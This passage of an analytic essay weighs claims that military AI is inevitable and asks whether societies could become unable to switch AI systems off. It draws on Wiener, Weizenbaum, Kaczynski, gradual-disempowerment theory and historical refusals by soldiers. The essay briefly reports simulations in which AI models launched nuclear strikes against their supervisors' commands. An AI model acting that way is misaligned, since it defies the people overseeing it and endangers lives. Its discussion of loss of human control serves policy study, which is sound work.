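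If Ding's theory is right, an invention brings little advantage until thousands of units can use it well, so a state that is a few months behind in the laboratory has not lost. That weakens one common reason for haste, but the theory also gives states a strong reason to begin spreading AI early.

Steckler's examples show the United States adopting AI slowly, but nobody in those examples decided that the country should do without it. Steckler wants the Pentagon to lower many of the barriers while keeping careful testing and human accountability. A supporter of inevitability can therefore accept the whole study and just expect dependence to come later. The barriers are also lower for software. Maven, for example, spread quickly while the drone programme was missing its target.

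Steckler also argues that a major war might leave no time to adjust, so a force would have to fight with what it had already built and practised. This is probably the best argument against the idea that militaries can wait and adopt AI only if they need it.

Some of the barriers to adopting a system also make it hard to drop once it is in service. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow. The drone took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the helicopters could handle. Units began leaving it behind when they went to war, yet Steckler's own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army kept the programme until 2025, even though it did not depend on the Shadow in any useful sense. A system that staff use every day would have far more defenders.

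### Can calling the weapons inevitable help to bring them about?

The political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, calls inevitability "a common refrain" among critics of the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. They argue that if the weapons are coming anyway, campaigning against them is a waste of time, and all that remains is to stay ahead of rivals or program the machines as humanely as possible. Critics who argue this way dismiss a ban without answering the arguments for one. Carpenter cites blinding lasers and expanding bullets as counterexamples. States banned expanding bullets in 1899, before armies had used them widely in wars between states.

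The claim that the weapons are inevitable could be self-fulfilling, though Carpenter doesn't argue this. A government might prefer mutual restraint but hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too, as in one of the payoff tables discussed earlier. Officials who put the chance at 75% would hold back, but if experts then persuaded them that the weapons were inevitable and their estimate fell to 50%, they would build. The rival, having done nothing new, would now see a real programme and have a reason to start its own.

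Nobody has measured this effect on an actual government, and a confident prediction is not enough to show that it is inevitable. In 2015, Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* predicted the opposite, and eleven years later there is still no ban.

Readers of Carpenter's post raised good objections. One noted that the laser treaty covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so states gave up very little. Another thought autonomous weapons had far more tactical value than lasers or expanding bullets. Given these objections, the examples show that some weapons are avoidable, but they don't prove Carpenter's conclusion that "no military technology is 'inevitable'". A warning about a rival's programme may also be true, and officials who believe it can hardly keep quiet just because of how others might react.

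### Is there an AI arms race?

Scharre (2021) argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that "arms race" misdescribes what states are doing, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon and military spending on it was too small to qualify. He uses a 1979 definition by the scholar Michael Wallace, in which military budgets normally grow by 4–5% a year after inflation, but two comparable rivals in an arms race increase theirs by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20–25%, because of each other. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

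That figure is now out of date. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $4.2 billion for AI computing infrastructure alone. The president has also asked for $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027, a one-year increase of about 50%. That increase would pass Wallace's threshold if Congress approved it, but it covers the whole military, and the definition also requires a rival to be doing the same. Other measures are no clearer. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* finds so little agreement on which statistics matter that people can support almost any story by choosing them carefully.

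More importantly, Scharre argues that talk of a race can make weapons less safe, because each side may be tempted to field systems before testing them properly. Rushing has led to deaths even without a foreign competitor. Because it was short of time, the Pentagon ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect while developing the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. In April 2000, that effect caused a V-22 to crash, killing 19 service members.

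People who believe in inevitability can reply that it hardly matters what the competition is called. Scharre accepts that states face a security dilemma over AI, which may push them all to automate more. Financial markets have a similar problem with trading programs that act in milliseconds, but a regulator can halt trading, and no one has that power over states. Scharre does not want the United States to stop competing, but he wants it to test its systems well and avoid rhetoric that encourages others to cut corners. His article therefore weakens the case for adopting military AI quickly much more than the case for adopting it at all.

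### Flawed people and imaginary machines

Schwarz and Renic, two scholars of the ethics of war, criticise a habit of reasoning that favours technology. They are responding to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that people in combat are so biased and emotional that autonomous weapons promise less unnecessary death. Heller does not claim that these weapons are inevitable, but if machines were certain to fight more lawfully than people, governments would have little reason to resist them.

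Schwarz and Renic object that Heller compares real soldiers with an ideal machine. Some of Heller's evidence comes from companies. One of them advertises a concealed-weapons detector, intended for places like hotels and shopping malls, as nearly 95% certain.

A detector's accuracy figure can mislead even if it is correct. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time about both armed and unarmed people, and ten people in a crowd of 1,000 carry guns. It will flag nine or ten of the armed people and about 50 of the unarmed ones, so roughly five out of six alarms will be false. In a war, people would also try to fool the detector.

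Critics also ask how armies use the technology. An operator working with Maven described approving as many as 80 targets in an hour. A system that is accurate in a laboratory may do much worse when its users work at that pace. Schwarz and Renic see a "fetishization of speed" behind such systems, and complain that the systems' supporters invoke great-power competition to silence critics.

Heller's best reply is that some objections to autonomous weapons would forbid them even if they killed fewer civilians. Schwarz and Renic think only people should make decisions to kill, so better performance would not settle the matter for them. Their practical criticism is easier to accept, but it applies to both sides. A fair comparison uses the machines that exist, and those keep improving. A weapon that fails the comparison today might pass it in five years, but no one could know without testing it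 under the conditions of war.

### What remains of the four claims

The evidence supports the claim that armed forces will use AI for some of their work. They already do, and no past ban offers a model for stopping them. Scharre and Lamberth compare a "no AI" rule to nineteenth-century states promising to fight without any industrial technology.

It is still uncertain whether commanders will plan and direct operations mainly through AI. The growth of Maven suggests that American commanders will, and no government is negotiating a ban on such software. But other militaries may lack the money or the willingness to reorganise, and officers who do not trust a system can leave it unused, as Apache crews did with the Shadow.

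Some defensive weapons have attacked without a person's approval for decades, but the evidence counts against the claim that governments cannot limit how far this practice spreads. States have stopped other weapons before they spread, and have kept to simple rules even in total war. However, autonomous weapons are more useful than most weapons that states gave up, and violations would be harder to detect. These weapons will probably spread unless states agree on a clear rule and find a way to check compliance.

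It is also unclear whether armed forces must come to depend on AI. Maven probably already meets the test in a major war, but partly because the Pentagon let it replace older tools. A military can adopt AI and still pay to keep another method ready, as the US Navy does with sextants. Slow adoption gives it some years to do so while people who know the older methods are still in service.

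## Could a whole society become unable to switch such systems off?

An army can keep a manual fallback only if the country behind it still has people, power stations and communications that work without AI. If those came to depend on AI too, a government might be unable to switch the systems off even if it wanted to. Writers have worried about this since at least 1960, but they disagree about what would prevent a shutdown.

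### Wiener and the problem of speed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can produce things that people did not put into them. Programs that learned to play checkers could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener thought people might eventually understand how such a machine reached its decisions, but that this could happen long after the machine had acted on them.

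In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of an automatic bottle factory programs it for maximum output. Unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The off switch worked throughout, but the owner didn't know in time to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because the body no longer senses its own position.

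Wiener also thought learning machines might one day control the button in a nuclear war. Designers could not train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the scoring rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" in a war that the country did not survive.

Annett and Giordano describe a modern version of the bottle factory, in which the data systems that inform a strike may also supply the evidence of what it achieved. Commanders then infer the results instead of observing them. Maven could create this problem because it handles both damage assessments and target lists. If the assessments are wrong, the war may appear to be going well when it isn't.

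Wiener's problem is mainly one of speed and information, so slower operations and independent observation would both reduce it. Neither would help people who knew they should stop a machine but depended on it too much to do so.

### Weizenbaum and programs without a theory

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was more worried about programs that nobody could explain. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he gave the example of Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. A user who doubts an answer from Mathlab can check it against a mathematical theory. But many programs used by governments and armed forces were not based on any such theory. Weizenbaum called them "enormous patchworks of programming techniques", and included the systems that selected targets in Vietnam, so an officer who doubted a target could not check it in this way.

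Weizenbaum developed the argument in a 1976 book. According to the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do*, he wanted to keep computers out of decisions such as battlefield planning, partly because large AI programs are incomprehensible. As a later example, the summary notes that a person could know how the chess computer Deep Blue worked without knowing why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov.

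*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about current weapons, warning that "models no one fully understands" may make lethal decisions. It contrasts such models with the Israeli Harpy, a late-1980s weapon that seeks out radar signals. The Harpy also chooses its own targets, but its simple tracking makes it predictable.

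People can use a tool they don't understand without becoming dependent on it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before scientists discovered how it worked, and they could have stopped at any time. Weizenbaum's explanation of dependence is more useful here. In an essay on the website Edge, Nicholas Carr relates Weizenbaum's view that computers became essential to a form of society they had helped to shape.

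For example, a headquarters that can process 100 targets a day will plan a war around that number. If software raises the limit to 5,000 and the next war plan assumes 5,000, the headquarters will need the software, but only to carry out a plan that the software made possible. The government could reduce this dependence by choosing a less ambitious plan, but it has much less freedom to do so if an enemy can also process 5,000 targets a day.

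### The passage that Joy quoted

The most direct version of the argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, an American terrorist whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. The Washington Post (1995) printed his manifesto after he offered to stop the attacks if it was published. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quoted part of it in an essay for Wired. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) criticized sensationalists for seizing on the quotation, although Joy's main concern was technology that could copy itself destructively.

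Kaczynski did not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or machines to seize it. He thought people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had no practical choice but to accept every decision. In the end, "turning them off would amount to suicide". The argument has four steps, and each needs a premise that Kaczynski did little to defend:

| Step | What has to be true | Reason for doubt |
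|---|---|---|
| People hand over decisions because machines get better results | People can tell which results are better | Wars are rare, and hitting more targets may not win them |
| Running the system becomes too complex for people | People do not keep simpler methods or the staff to use them | Armies can pay for both, as the US Navy does with sextants |
| Switching the machines off would be suicidal | People must switch everything off at once, without substitutes | They could withdraw or replace one system at a time |
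| The machines are therefore in effective control | People cannot change what the machines do either | A country cannot live without electricity, but it still decides how to run the grid |

The third step depends heavily on timing. Suppose AI performs 40 tasks that a country's defence requires, and people could safely take back four of them a year. Switching off the AI tomorrow would be a disaster, but people could be doing all 40 tasks again in ten years. If the country hands six new tasks a year to AI in the meantime, it will never get there. Even if it hands over no new tasks, it might have to spend those ten years with a weaker defence than its rivals, a problem that a company giving up AI would not face in the same form.

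The last step of Kaczynski's argument is the weakest. People who cannot switch a system off may still be able to correct it, retrain it or replace it with a competitor's. Claude never controlled the Pentagon, even though the Pentagon could not have replaced it overnight. His conclusion would hold only if people had also lost the knowledge or the authority to make such changes.

His remedy, the destruction of industrial society, doesn't follow from the argument either. If switching the systems off suddenly would amount to suicide, that is a reason to withdraw from them carefully and to keep alternatives ready.

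### When a state no longer needs its people

Kaczynski also considered a future in which only a small elite controls the machines. Everyone else would be "superfluous", because the elite would no longer need their work. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues turned a similar worry into a more careful theory, called gradual disempowerment, which requires neither a cruel elite nor a rebellious machine. States have listened to citizens partly because they needed them as soldiers, workers and taxpayers. As AI takes over more of this work, a government loses less by ignoring citizens.

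A strike shows how this could happen. Suppose taxes on wages supply 80% of a government's revenue. If a tenth of the workforce stops working, the government loses about 8% of its income, which it will notice within weeks. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and taxes on wages supply only 10% of revenue, the same strike reduces the government's income by 1%. Workers still have the right to strike, but striking gives them much less leverage.

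States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates collect little income tax from their citizens and rely heavily on foreign workers, and their rulers do not have to win national elections. Norway also became rich from oil but remained a democracy, and it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. This suggests that a country may be able to keep such institutions after losing the conditions that helped to create them, but might not be able to build them afterwards.

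Governments also listen to some people whose labour they do not need. Retired people do not fight in wars and do little paid work, but politicians in many democracies seek their support because they vote. However, pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state does need, many of whom are their children. No country has tested whether voting would still influence a government if almost nobody had any other way to put pressure on it.

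The theory also assumes that AI could do most of a state's work. But Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, governments will still need many officials, who can object, resign or strike.

### The military version

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz apply the theory of gradual disempowerment to armed forces. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In their account, commanders compare people with faster and perhaps cheaper AI systems, and keep concluding that the AI should take over. Refusing may even look irresponsible. Operations then become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully.

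Their most unusual suggestion is that each country might insist on its adversaries keeping people in control of their armed forces. It would do so even without trusting the enemy's officers, because an autonomous system that pursued military objectives without compassion might be worse.

This gives rivals a shared interest that most arms control lacks, since a government that wants faster weapons may still prefer the other side's to wait for a person. But each side would have to accept the same limit, and neither could easily check that the other was obeying it. Human control also doesn't guarantee restraint, since people have started every war so far.

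Fujimoto and Benz cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre in September 1983 when its computers reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov distrusted the system and reported a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could leave room for such disobedience.

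They also cite simulations in which AI models disobeyed in the opposite direction, launching nuclear strikes against their supervisors' commands. The models are now old and the wars were simulated, so this is weak evidence about what a current system would do. But it does show why a machine that replaced Petrov would need to refuse at the right time, as well as be able to refuse.

### Soldiers who refused

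Petrov prevented a possible mistake, but soldiers have also refused to use force against their own people. Such a refusal helped bring down Tsar Nicholas II in 1917. The day after troops in Petrograd fired on demonstrators, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment mutinied. Much of the garrison soon joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days.

French conscripts helped save an elected government in 1961, when four retired generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within a week. In 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament during the three-day coup against Mikhail Gorbachev.

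These cases support the claim that rulers need soldiers' consent, but refusal does not always work. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other commanders obeyed, soldiers killed at least several hundred people, and Xu went to prison.

Military refusal to use force does not always help democracy either. In 1920 German army leaders would not fire on rebel troops who were marching on Berlin to overthrow the elected government. A general strike and civil servants who refused to cooperate defeated the rebels within days. Because one group can make up for another's failure in this way, losing several kinds of leverage at once would be worse than losing one.

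An order is less likely to be carried out when more people have to cooperate. If 20 commanders each have an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is only about 12%. If one officer with the same chance of refusing controls the whole force through software, the chance is 90%. In reality the choices are not independent, since mutinies spread, as in Petrograd, and so does fear. A single refusal may also achieve nothing, as Xu's did. But an army of machines would remove many separate chances to refuse, and the few people left might have chosen each other or built hidden loyalties into the system.

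### Small armies and democracy

Small professional armies have mostly not endangered democracy, which suggests that democracy does not require governments to need large numbers of citizens as soldiers. Britain gave most men the vote by 1884, while it relied on a volunteer army, and did not introduce conscription until 1916. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and continued to hold elections. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy.

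Britain also offers some support for the other side. It gave the vote to nearly all men, and to many women, only in 1918, after it had needed millions of them as soldiers and munitions workers in the First World War.

None of these countries is a good test of an AI army. Soldiers in a small professional force can still refuse an order, and Costa Rica's leaders had no army to turn against the public. All three governments also still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. The cases therefore show that a democracy can do without mass military service, but not that it could survive if a few people commanded a large force that needed hardly anyone to run it.

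### The case for slower change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to improve quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they criticise both "technological determinism", the view that superintelligent AI will overcome every practical obstacle, and people who treat today's institutions as fixed and want to fit the technology to them.

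Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. For them, the next question is how to make testing faster and more efficient. They want societies to reform their institutions and put more effort into resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

Their argument is about society in general, but the Iran campaign fits it fairly well, since something other than targeting speed limited most of the campaign. Steckler's study of the eight barriers inside the American military also supports it.

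Kapoor and Narayanan make a stronger claim about the delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that in safety-critical fields, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Maven's rapid growth since 2025 is evidence against such a long delay, although the project was already eight years old by then. Target recognition aboard drones has spread much more slowly.

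A slow transition gives a society time to keep alternatives ready, but the society has to use the time for that. Some of the obstacles that slow adoption are also safeguards. Reformers can save a week by removing a pointless form, but if they remove a test to save a week, they may lose the last opportunity to find a fault before a war. Kapoor and colleagues favour reforming the obstacles rather than removing them all, but a government in a hurry may find it easier to remove them all.

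### Where the two sides disagree on the facts

Some of the dispute is about what AI can do. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. If the gap lasts, armies may automate target recognition but still need people to decide what a war is for. If it closes, gradual disempowerment becomes more likely. Models are improving too quickly for one set of tests to settle which will happen.

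People who fear gradual disempowerment also expect laws and elections to weaken once governments no longer need their citizens. Kapoor and colleagues consider institutions an important source of stability, provided that people reform them. Norway is mild evidence for Kapoor and colleagues' view, but no state has yet stopped needing soldiers, workers and taxpayers all at once.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to power grids, transport and communications in the United States, and that replacing workers will leave fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. But they think governments and companies can still add protections at a reasonable cost if they act soon. They compare the situation to that of utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

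### Early signs of irreversible dependence

Heavy use of AI would not be enough to show that a society had lost the ability to turn back. Fujimoto and Benz suggest following changes over long periods, because each loss of control may be too small to notice. Several measurements would help:

- **Recovery time.** Yearly exercises without AI could show how long people take to restore the work by other means. A rise from three days to three weeks would be a warning, especially if deskilling meant that fewer people could take part each time.
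- **Handover and recovery rates.** If ministries give AI six essential tasks a year and could take back only four, their dependence is growing faster than they could undo it.
- **Circular dependence.** Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI needs electricity and communications, while those networks increasingly need AI. If engineers could not restart the grid without a data centre, and the data centre had no power without the grid, a long blackout could become very hard to end.
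- **People needed to use force.** If a government could put down a nationwide protest with 200 operators, where it once needed 50,000 soldiers and police, refusal would be a much weaker check.
- **Power to make changes.** Officials who can still retrain or replace a system have kept some control, even if they cannot do without it. The danger is greater if only the supplier can change it, and greater still if nobody can.

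The clearest sign of such dependence would be a government knowing that a system had a dangerous fault, wanting to stop using it, and keeping it running because it had no alternative. The use of Maven after the Minab strike does not fit that description, because the known error was in the target records and the Pentagon showed no wish to stop. A government that could not give up a faulty system might keep its dependence secret, since admitting it would tell an enemy what to attack.
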